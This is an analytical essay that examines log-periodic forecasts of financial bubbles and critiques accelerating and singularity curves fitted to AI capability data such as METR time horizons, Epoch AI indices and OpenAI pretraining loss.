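The group's best-known failure was a forecast for a market that was already falling. Sornette and his colleagues call a long decline an antibubble if it follows a version of the log-periodic formula in which the oscillations slow down with time after the peak. In *The US 2000-2002 Market Descent*, Sornette and Zhou (2002) fitted such a curve to the S&P 500 from August 2000 to August 2002, guided by the index's resemblance to the Nikkei eleven years earlier. They expected a temporary recovery, a further fall and a broad low in the first half of 2004.

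A simpler calculation gave a similar date. The gaps between the index's five sharpest lows were 69, 105, 170 and 305 days. If the next gap grew by the same ratio as the last one, it would be about 547 days, and the next low would fall on 21 January 2004. The market reached its lowest close on 9 October 2002, about six weeks after the data ended.

Sornette updated the forecast on his website as new prices came in. In *When Stock Market Models Crash*, LeCompte compared the updates with the actual index.

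| Forecast made | Low expected in 2004 | Level expected in mid-2005 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Below 700 | About 800 |
| October to December 2002 | Well below 700 | Below 800 |
| February to May 2003 | Just below 600 | About 620 |
| June to November 2003 | Above 600 | About 650 |
| Actual index | Above 1,100 in mid-2004 | About 1,200 |

The updates made the forecast worse. It was lowest in the spring of 2003, just as a long recovery was starting, and barely rose during the rest of the year. Sornette and Zhou stood by the prediction that year in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent*, replying to criticism from Sornette's former co-author Johansen.

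That October, Zhou and Sornette argued in *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market "Antibubble"* that the index was still declining when measured in euros, pounds or gold. They thought low US interest rates had inflated its value in dollars. But even in euros, the index fell only about 3% from late August 2002 to June 2004, whereas the original forecast implied a fall of more than a quarter.

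In December 2004, Sornette suspended the forecasts and acknowledged that they "have not been verified". He said the model considered only how investors imitate one another and left out the economy and the central bank. He resumed the forecasts in May 2005 with a more elaborate version of the formula. In *Fundamental Factors versus Herding in the 2000-2005 US Stock Market and Prediction*, Zhou and Sornette found that this version fitted better than models with economic factors and concluded that the market was "not yet ready for a solid recovery". According to LeCompte, the new curve put the index at about 1,080 at the end of 2005 and 980 at the end of 2006. The index closed those years at 1,248 and 1,418.

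Jiang and colleagues accept that the 2002 forecast failed, but they want to score antibubbles separately because a bubble has a critical time at which it should end and an antibubble doesn't. That reason is sensible, but the successful 1999 Nikkei forecast was also for an antibubble, so it would have to be excluded from the bubble record too.

### The Financial Bubble Experiment

In November 2009, Sornette's group at ETH Zurich began an experiment that prevented them from hiding failed forecasts (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009, *The Financial Bubble Experiment*). They scanned thousands of price series each week, wrote up their most confident forecasts and kept the documents secret. They published only a digital fingerprint of each document, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the text. About six months later, they released the documents so that anyone could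 check them against the fingerprints.

The procedure guaranteed that the forecasts were genuine and that readers would see all of them, but it did not define success in advance. Sornette and colleagues admit that a precise definition would have been desirable, but they left it for later. They judged the results mainly by the largest price fall after the forecast, the share of days on which the price rose, and the growth rate.

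The first round covered four assets.

| Asset | 60% window for the end | 90% window for the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | 19 October to 17 December 2009 | Growth stopped within the windows; an 11% fall began about two weeks after them |
| European corporate bond index | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | 11 October 2009 to 9 February 2010 | Growth had slowed from 20% to 9% a year by September; largest later fall 0.7% |
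| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | 13 October 2009 to 7 September 2010 | A 13% fall over 68 days began within the windows |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | 5 December 2009 to 9 April 2010 | A 12% fall within the windows, then a strong recovery |

The group judged that the Brazil and gold forecasts had succeeded, the bond bubble had ended before they published, and cotton was still in a bubble. They said a newer bubble index would have kept them from choosing the bonds, for which only 11 of 619 fitted windows had shown the pattern. ETH Zurich's news article, also called *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), gave a more favorable account, reporting that all four assets had undergone a "regime shift" either within the forecast window or shortly before it.

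These price falls are weak evidence without a benchmark. If a price moves at random by about 1% a day, with no trend, its largest fall over six months averages about 13%. The fall in gold also didn't end its long rise. Gold futures reached about $1,890 an ounce in August 2011, more than 50% above their December 2009 peak. The group was right about cotton, which more than doubled by March 2011 and then collapsed.

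In the second round, in May 2010, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) named seven bubbles and gave windows for when four of them would end. One of the four was the Nasdaq, a US share index with many technology companies. Its 60% window ran from 5 July to 12 August, but the index had already peaked on 23 April, and it reached its lowest close of the year on 2 July, three days before the window opened.

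The third round was much larger, with 27 assets and 25 end windows. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) scored each diagnosis and each window as 1, 0 or −1, and called the scores "somewhat subjective". They gave the top score to 24 of the 27 diagnoses and more than half of the windows. They gave the lowest score to the windows for Taiwan's share index, Starbucks and the equipment-rental company United Rentals.

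A single market-wide fall decided much of the result, so the 25 windows were far from independent tests. More than three-quarters of the assets had a major correction within three days of the last price the group used. In 23 cases the 90% window had already opened when the group uploaded the fingerprint on 12 November 2010, so a fall at the time of publication could count as a success. The technology company F5 Networks, the Jakarta share index, Starbucks and United Rentals avoided the correction, and their windows scored 1, 0, −1 and −1 respectively.

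The scoring could be generous. The cotton forecast got the top score with a 60% window of just 12 and 13 November. The price fell sharply that month from about $1.50 a pound, but by March it had passed $2.

### Tests by other researchers

Gustavsson, Levén and Sjögren (2016), in *The timing of the popping*, applied the model to selected historical bubbles. They found faster-than-exponential growth with oscillations. The predicted end dates were mostly accurate but depended heavily on the day the forecast was made. They suggest reading a predicted date as the start of a period when bad news could burst the bubble. This reading fits how crashes happen, but it makes the forecast harder to refute unless the analyst also says when the period ends.

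In *Forecasting Bubble Bursts*, the same economists, Sjögren, Levén and Gustavsson (2020), looked more closely at the shifting dates in one mature and two emerging markets. They found that the predicted date depended on where the price was in its current oscillation, and that the latest price movements had most influence when there were few data and no clear oscillation yet. They advise following a bubble as it develops instead of relying on one estimate. This produces many predicted dates, and one of them may well be right by luck.

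Yan and colleagues compared their signals with random alarms, but for rebounds after accelerating falls rather than for crashes. They fitted the formula to 11,662 windows of the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2009. They used the data before 1975 to identify features of the fits that tended to precede rebounds, then tested an alarm based on those features on later data. For the same amount of time on alert, it caught many more rebounds than random alarms would have.

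Random alarms are too weak a benchmark for these rebound forecasts. Yan and colleagues define a rebound as a day whose price is the lowest in the 200 days before and the 200 days after it. An alarm that sounds whenever the price is at a 200-day low would catch every rebound, and in a mostly rising market it would be silent on most days. The log-periodic alarm would have to beat this simple rule to show that its formula adds predictive value.

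Investors would also need a test of whether trading on the signals makes money. In *You Should Look at Didier Sornette's Work Again*, LeCompte objects that the Chinese forecasts came without one. Selling early can be expensive even if the bubble is real, because prices may rise a long way before they fall.

### Gold and AI shares

Grobys reports in *Is gold in the process of a bubble formation?* that the model reliably predicted the gold bubbles of the 1970s, including the one that peaked in January 1980. But for the bubble that peaked in August 2011, it gave a critical time in July 2007. An investor who sold then would have missed a rise of more than 150%.

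Grobys used prices from December 2015 to June 2024 to predict that the current gold bubble will end on 6 October 2029. It is too early to check the forecast, but there are reasons to doubt it. His fitted curve reaches about $14,300 an ounce at the critical time, roughly six times the price at the end of his data. He also limited the frequency ω to between 5 and 15, and the best fit put it at exactly 15. This suggests that the limit kept the estimate from going higher, which weakens Grobys's argument that the similar values of ω across his fits are a sign of stability.

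Recent work on AI-related shares offers less to check against outcomes. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes a 2025 method by Cao and colleagues that combines log-periodic signals with measures of investor sentiment and media hype to produce a bubble confidence score. This score does not forecast when a bubble will end. The review considers the method especially relevant to AI but warns that such a model can be overfitted to past data.

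Other researchers test for periods of explosive price growth without assuming a critical time. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) applied a standard version of this test to inflation-adjusted monthly Nasdaq values from 1975 to 2025 and found no explosive episode during the AI rally of 2020 to 2025. But bubbles in individual companies can be missed in an index. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) studies Nvidia, Broadcom and Tesla separately, and notes that their volatility changes too much for an older version of the test, which assumes constant volatility. These tests can date an explosive episode that has already begun, but they don't predict its end.

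### The forecast for about 2052

In the group's longest-range forecast, published in 2001, Johansen and Sornette argued that world population, economic output and share indices were all heading for a change of regime in 2052, give or take ten years. The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem because the three series are closely connected. Larger populations produce more, and share prices partly reflect what companies produce.

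They also predicted that international share markets would consolidate for five to ten years from about 1999. This was a good forecast for the United States, where the S&P 500 was about 24% lower at the end of 2009 than at the end of 1999.

In *A finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the US equity market*, Grobys (2023) re-estimated Johansen and Sornette's long-range critical date. They had used the Dow Jones index from 1790 to 1999, while he used the monthly S&P 500 from 1871 to November 2022. His estimate was June 2050, with a 95% interval from December 2043 to December 2050.

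Grobys's date falls within Johansen and Sornette's range of 2042 to 2062, as does almost every plausible date. He nevertheless concludes that the change of regime will come significantly earlier than they expected, because 2052 lies just outside his interval. The similar result does not independently confirm their forecast either, as most of his data come from years they had already covered. His interval is also much too narrow, since acceptable fits in his later study of the same monthly series gave critical times from a few years to more than a century ahead.

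The years since 1999 don't show the acceleration that the forecast requires. Grobys cites Sornette's figures for the Dow's average growth, about 3% a year from 1780 to 1930 and 7% from 1930 to 2000. From the end of 1999 to the end of 2024, the Dow grew by about 5.4% a year, although that period begins near a market peak. Grobys sees further acceleration in the decade after February 2009, when he says the index rose by more than 20% a year. With compounding, his figures give about 12% a year, and that decade began at the bottom of a financial crisis.

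### Detecting a bubble and dating its end

Sornette's group recognised several real bubbles while they were still growing, including those in US housing, oil and Chinese shares. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how often the same method flagged prices that simply kept rising, and how many bubbles it missed. False alarms matter a great deal when researchers scan thousands of series. Even at the 0.2% rate that Lin and colleagues found in simulated prices, 5,000 series with no bubble would produce about ten false alarms.

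The record for dates is weaker. The best advance forecast gave a window about a month wide that included the Shanghai peak, but the forecast for China in 2007 was months late, and the later gold fit was wrong by four years. The simulations suggest that large errors are likely even when prices follow the formula exactly. A signal might justify concern about the coming months, but there is little evidence that an investor can use it to choose which month to sell.

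Unpublished failures make both records look better than they are. Gustavsson and colleagues wrote that earlier studies had presented only successful predictions. If analysts made 30 forecasts, each with a one-in-six chance of being right by luck, and published only the successes, readers would see about five correct forecasts and no wrong ones. The sealed experiment solved this problem for its own forecasts, but the researchers chose the assets and graded the results themselves. In a stronger version, they would fix the list of assets and the definition of success beforehand, have someone else score the forecasts, and compare them with those of a simple rival rule applied to the same prices.

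## Growth curves fitted to AI capability measures

Since 2025, people have fitted accelerating curves to AI benchmarks too. Progress in programming and mathematics has clearly sped up since late 2024, but the data don't show whether it moved to a faster steady pace or is still accelerating. Three of the singularity dates from these fits have already passed, and the measured quantity is still finite.

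### Eight curves and four measures

The most careful comparison is the one that Epoch AI published in April 2026. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. For the last two, Epoch AI gave each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumed that

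probability of a right answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This puts models that answered different questions on one scale.

The table shows what each of Epoch AI's eight curves, fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon, means for the horizon itself.

| Curve | Formula | What it means for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Exponential growth |
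| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Exponential growth, with a jump and a new rate for reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Exponential growth, with at most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Slightly faster than exponential |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Growth rate rises by equal amounts each year |
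| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Growth rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Double-exponential growth |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at t₀ |

Only the hyperbola has a singularity.

Every measure except WeirdML showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated rather than followed a single straight line. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best six-month predictions across these three measures. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024. Their line starts higher than the line for other models and rises two to three times as steeply. For the time horizon, this means faster exponential growth, with no singularity.

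Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the top-ranked curve. To test how stable the rankings were, Epoch AI repeated the comparison after dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the observations for its daily series, and kept any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials. Too many curves met this threshold for Epoch AI to settle on a growth rate.

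The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight, which the test doesn't remove. Epoch AI chose its candidate curves in 2026, when it was well known that reasoning models had changed the trend. The earliest data windows end before any such model existed, so a forecaster at the time would have had no reason to draw two lines. The smooth curves needed less hindsight, so their near-tie with the split is more impressive.

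On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions AI companies have not been training them for. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could easily go undetected. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have worked hardest to improve their models. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up as much.

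Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up again since then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The shape of the curve is again unclear, because dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, also fitted the same points well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one. As with Hanson's growth eras, a series of ever steeper lines looks much like a single accelerating curve.

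### METR's time horizons

Most of the curve-fitting has used METR's time horizon, partly because its units are easy to understand. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, usually about four times, and averages how long the successful attempts took. It then reads each AI model's horizon off a fitted curve that relates the model's success rate to task length.

The doubling time of the horizon has fallen considerably. The single-year figures come from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the latest from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

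| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Reported in November 2026 | About 110 days (3.6 months) | Tenfold |

The horizon was about an hour in early 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If it had kept doubling every 196 days, it would have reached only about nine hours. A single exponential therefore fits the whole period since 2019 poorly, and growth has been superexponential in the sense that its percentage rate has risen.

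The current doubling time alone is little help in predicting a singularity. A horizon currently doubling every 3.6 months could reach infinity in five months if B = 1, or in more than four years if B = 0.1.

The horizons are also imprecise. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts the usual margin of error at a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. The note's writer had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's February progress report (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less.

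Growth rates are more reliable than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the line without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR gave the longest tasks to its best engineers, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this. METR (2026) also changed its tasks in January 2026 and again got a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, although the points fit a straight line slightly less closely.

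### A hyperbola fitted to time horizons

In August 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong fitted a hyperbola to METR's horizons:

H = C/(t_c − t)^q

Here H is the horizon and q is 1/B. Each value of q gave a different singularity date.

| q | B | Fitted singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 11 December 2027 |

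The fit kept improving until q reached about 40. Such a high value should have been a warning, because a hyperbola with a very large q and a distant singularity is practically an exponential. The user ruled out values above 3 by assuming that an AI able to do month-long tasks would, within a few months, be able to do tasks of any length. A METR researcher's remark had inspired this assumption, but he replied that he hadn't meant it.

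The user reported that the hyperbola fitted much better than an exponential. With q = 2, its total squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential. But another user checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola by minimising errors in the horizon, and the exponential by minimising errors in the horizon's logarithm. The comparison used errors in the horizon, which only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimise.

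This matters because the horizons vary so widely. A 10% error is about 14 minutes for GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but only 24 seconds for GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes. Once squared, the error for GPT-5 counts more than a thousand times as much. When both curves were fitted with the same method, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fit better when both fits used logarithms. The original poster accepted the correction and added it to the top of the post.

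We can now compare both kinds of curve with later measurements. The table uses the exponential from the rebuttal, which doubles about every 137 days, and hyperbolas calculated from the dates in the original post, counting a month as 167 working hours. The horizon for November 2025 comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, and the one for February 2026 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

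| Date | Exponential | Hyperbola, q = 3 | Hyperbola, q = 5 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | 3.9 hours | 5.0 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Early February 2026 | 5.6 hours | 10 hours | 7.4 hours | About 12 hours |
| 20 November 2026 | 24 hours | Infinite | About 120 hours | Up to 27 hours |

For the first six months, the hyperbolas were more accurate than the exponential, and in February an observer could reasonably have concluded that the original post was right after all. By November, the exponential was within a few hours of METR's best figure. The hyperbola with q = 3 had passed its singularity five days earlier, and even the hyperbola with q = 5, whose singularity is still a year away, was more than four times too high.

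The February and November estimates come from different sets of tasks, so they aren't fully comparable. The rise from 12 to 27 hours is little more than one doubling, whereas a doubling every 3.6 months would give between two and three. The 95% interval for February ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high. A single noisy estimate can also mislead forecasters. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. In March, after seeing the February estimate, Cotra described that forecast as much too conservative, but it now looks close to right.

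The rebuttal's author found that a double exponential and an S-curve fitted about equally well, did not claim that growth would stay exponential, and advised extreme caution about extrapolating any of these curves beyond the short term. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches the same conclusion with a fuller statistical model. Four shapes, including one that levels off, fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts. The horizon reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if ability grows linearly, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 if it grows quadratically. A commenter pointed out that the analysis leaves out models from before 2023, and guessed that including them would favour a straight line or a slight upward bend.

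### An S-curve fitted to the same data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that progress might be about to level off. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth in hours per year begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

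This comparison has the same flaw as the hyperbola post, because METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, while the S-curve was fitted to the horizons themselves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

The simple S-curve already looked doubtful when the paper appeared. The curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which falls on 6 June 2025. The record-setting models released just before and just after that date, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had horizons of about 1.5 and 1.8 hours, which puts the ceiling at about three and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model that wasn't among the 15, was nearly five hours.

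Their main model treats the horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. They estimate that the first reached its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second will reach its in June 2026. They also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially while new curves keep arriving, and levels off after the last. On this view, each S-curve is a breakthrough, and steady exponential growth depends on a continuing sequence of them.

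The two-part model follows METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it. At the long-run rate of doubling, the horizon would have been five or six hours by then. In the model, reasoning can add at most about one more doubling after its inflection point, so the ceiling should be near ten hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, well above that. Either reasoning contributed more than the model allowed, or another advance took over. The second possibility would fit the theory, which doesn't predict when breakthroughs will stop. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, but so far their S-curves have held up less well than the exponential.

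### A singularity in the number of papers

Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) is partly a joke, but its method illustrates a real problem. Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each of five series: scores on the knowledge test MMLU, the amount of AI text a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code that GitHub Copilot writes, and the number of arXiv preprints about "emergent" AI behaviour.

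Pedersen searched for one singularity date that would suit all five measures, but the best fit was always at the latest date the search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. Pedersen therefore checked each series separately, and only the count of papers fitted best at a finite date, which was in 2034. Without that series, the best date returned to the search limit. A reader later found errors in three of the MMLU scores, but correcting them did not change the 2034 date.

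Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate and that only human excitement is accelerating. But some of the series Pedersen used could never have shown a singularity, because MMLU scores and the share of code can't exceed 100%, and there were only two data points for Copilot. Pedersen also took the logarithm of text per dollar, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth. Two months later, Epoch AI found clear acceleration in measures that have more room to rise.

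The singularity date for the papers is doubtful too, because the method compares the hyperbola only with a straight line. An exponential also bends upwards, so a hyperbola fits it better than a line does. A hyperbola bends as sharply as an exponential with growth rate s when its singularity is 2/s away. For a count of papers growing at a steady 25% a year, the method would therefore produce a singularity about eight years after the middle of the data, even though exponential growth has no singularity. Pedersen's date can't be checked against later data before 2034.

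### Whether a horizon can become infinite

Those who expect time horizons to grow superexponentially mostly rely on a conceptual argument rather than past data. They argue that people can work on projects of almost any length because they have general skills, such as making a plan and noticing when it is failing. An AI that mastered these skills would have no limit on the length of task it could complete. Its horizon would have to become infinite at some finite date, which is impossible under exponential growth. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, originally gave exponential and superexponential growth equal weight. One of its forecasters has said that the reasons were mainly conceptual and that the measurements so far hardly distinguish between the two.

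A simple model shows how an AI's time horizon could become infinite at a finite date. Suppose the AI makes mistakes that cause it to fail a task at a constant rate of r per hour of human working time. It then completes a task that takes a human t hours with probability e^(−rt), and its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 0.69/r hours. If r halves every year, the horizon doubles every year, which is exponential growth. If r instead falls by the same amount each year, it reaches zero at a finite date, and the horizon grows to infinity as that date approaches.

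| Year | Fatal mistakes per hour | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.7 hours |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 hours |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.4 hours |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.8 hours |
| 4 | 0 | Infinite |

The horizon follows a hyperbola with B = 1, even though the AI improves by the same amount every year. The horizon becomes infinite because the AI has stopped making mistakes.

Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, argued that it was unreasonable to give a superexponential fit to METR's measurements more than about 5% weight. He left aside the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, so his argument was about what to expect without that feedback. He doubted that general skills let people complete projects of any length. In another model he suggested, a task is as hard as its hardest step, and a longer task is more likely to contain a very hard one. If each step's difficulty is random, an AI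 with horizon H completes a task of length t with probability

H/(H + t)

However good an AI becomes, it will probably fail at tasks that are long enough. The logarithm of the horizon H behaves like a chess rating, and if it rises steadily, H grows exponentially. People who doubt that growth will stay exponential find it very hard to believe that each doubling of H would keep requiring as much extra computing power as the last.

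The two models differ in how much the horizon shrinks when METR requires 80% success instead of 50%. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon in Hilton's model, and a little under a third if the rate of mistakes is constant. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports GPT-5 horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, so the 80% horizon is less than a fifth of the 50% horizon. That is closer to Hilton's model, but neither model fits well, and GPT-5 is only one AI system.

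The GPT-5 result also counted against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*. A commenter noted that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times GPT-5's figure in August. The 50% horizon only about doubled in the rest of the year. Horizon growth could still become superexponential later, since the argument from general skills requires only that it do so eventually.

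The definition of the time horizon may prevent it from becoming infinite. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, so an AI could be better than any person at five-year projects and still fail at most of them. The AI Futures Project accepts this point. Defining the horizon relative to human performance avoids the problem but makes the estimate very unstable. If the success rates of AI and people fall at nearly the same speed as tasks get longer, a tiny change in either rate can greatly change the task length at which they cross. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates a horizon of more than 800,000 years relative to human performance and warns against taking the number seriously. Better data on how people perform would probably change it enormously.

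### The problem of scale

AI ability has no natural unit, unlike world population and output. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "improving exponentially" need a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of heating. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

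The same progress can therefore follow different curves depending on how it is measured. In Epoch AI's formula for the probability of a correct answer, each added unit of ability multiplies a model's odds of answering a given question correctly by a fixed factor, so the odds grow exponentially if ability rises linearly. Similarly, for much of the record, the ECI has risen steadily while the time horizon has grown exponentially. In the example of the AI that makes fewer mistakes each year, the horizon grows hyperbolically toward a singularity, while mistakes per hour fall in a straight line to zero and give no reason to speak of one.

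Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal improvements either. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without this assumption. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

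Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but their result affects how to interpret the change in pace. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to early 2025, the best models passed through the easy range, where their horizons could grow quickly with little real improvement. Each doubling since then has required more improvement, yet the doublings have come faster, so the measured horizons, if anything, understate the acceleration.

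A change of scale can't explain every difference between measures, because some of them measure different skills. All sensible measures of a single skill should rise together as an AI improves at it, even if their curves differ in shape, but a curve fitted to one skill need not apply to another. METR's note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests that require judgement, in which METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

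The gap is especially large for everyday work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a benchmark-based estimate with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. For 80% success, the benchmark estimate for September 2026 was about 27 hours, while OpenAI's was about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark extrapolations suggest. Some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have completed. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no AI could exceed 80% success on tasks of any length. Four months is also a short period for measuring growth. But if horizons on real work do grow more slowly, the acceleration in METR's series will partly reflect its choice of tasks.

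## Whether AI progress data show feedback

AI progress has sped up on several measures, possibly because AI now helps with AI research. But hiring, faster growth in computing power or a new training method could cause the same acceleration. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released the kind of internal data that AI companies rarely share. The data make it likely that AI is speeding up its own development, but they don't yet show whether that speedup will lead to further speedups.

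### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining a language model produces a base model. Companies then train it further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and training reinforces whatever worked. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures only how well the base model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the base model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

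In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses, which meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls more in nine months than it did in the previous three or four years.

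Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown instead. In these laws, loss approaches a floor, and the part above the floor shrinks as a power of training compute. If compute grows by the same percentage every year, that part also shrinks by a constant percentage, so loss falls by less each year. Steady growth in compute therefore can't explain the steeper line.

The ratio of seven is less reliable than the break itself because the earlier slope was so close to zero. If the later slope stays at 0.156, changing the earlier slope from 0.022 to 0.039 lowers the ratio to four. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

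Model size also affects the series. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had a loss similar to GPT-5.5's. OpenAI could therefore reach that level a year before the break by using more compute, and part of the later fall in loss may reflect a return to larger models.

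Mowshowitz also points out that a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model, may have distorted the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new pieces are longer, each is harder to predict, and loss per piece goes up even if the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could have hidden progress in 2024 and made the earlier slope look too flat. The change couldn't have produced a sharp fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve gets its shape from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

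### Why capability scores did not break too

If base models suddenly improved much faster, one might expect benchmark scores to speed up at the same time. According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026.

Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149.

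A METR note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, offers a related explanation for the missing break. Some models make better use of extra output, such as long chains of reasoning before an answer, and this can raise a model's benchmark scores even if its base model has hardly improved. Both indices let models write as much as they need. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way before 2026 and mainly through pretraining since.

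A made-up example shows how the two trends could fit together.

| Year | Points gained from pretraining | Points gained from better use of output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2026 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Loss would fall much faster in the second year, while the capability index would keep rising in a straight line. If so, the loss data reflect a change in the source of progress, not an overall acceleration. METR offers this only as a possible explanation. Limiting every model to short answers would be one way to test it. If the explanation is right, scores should then start rising faster in early 2026, when loss began falling faster.

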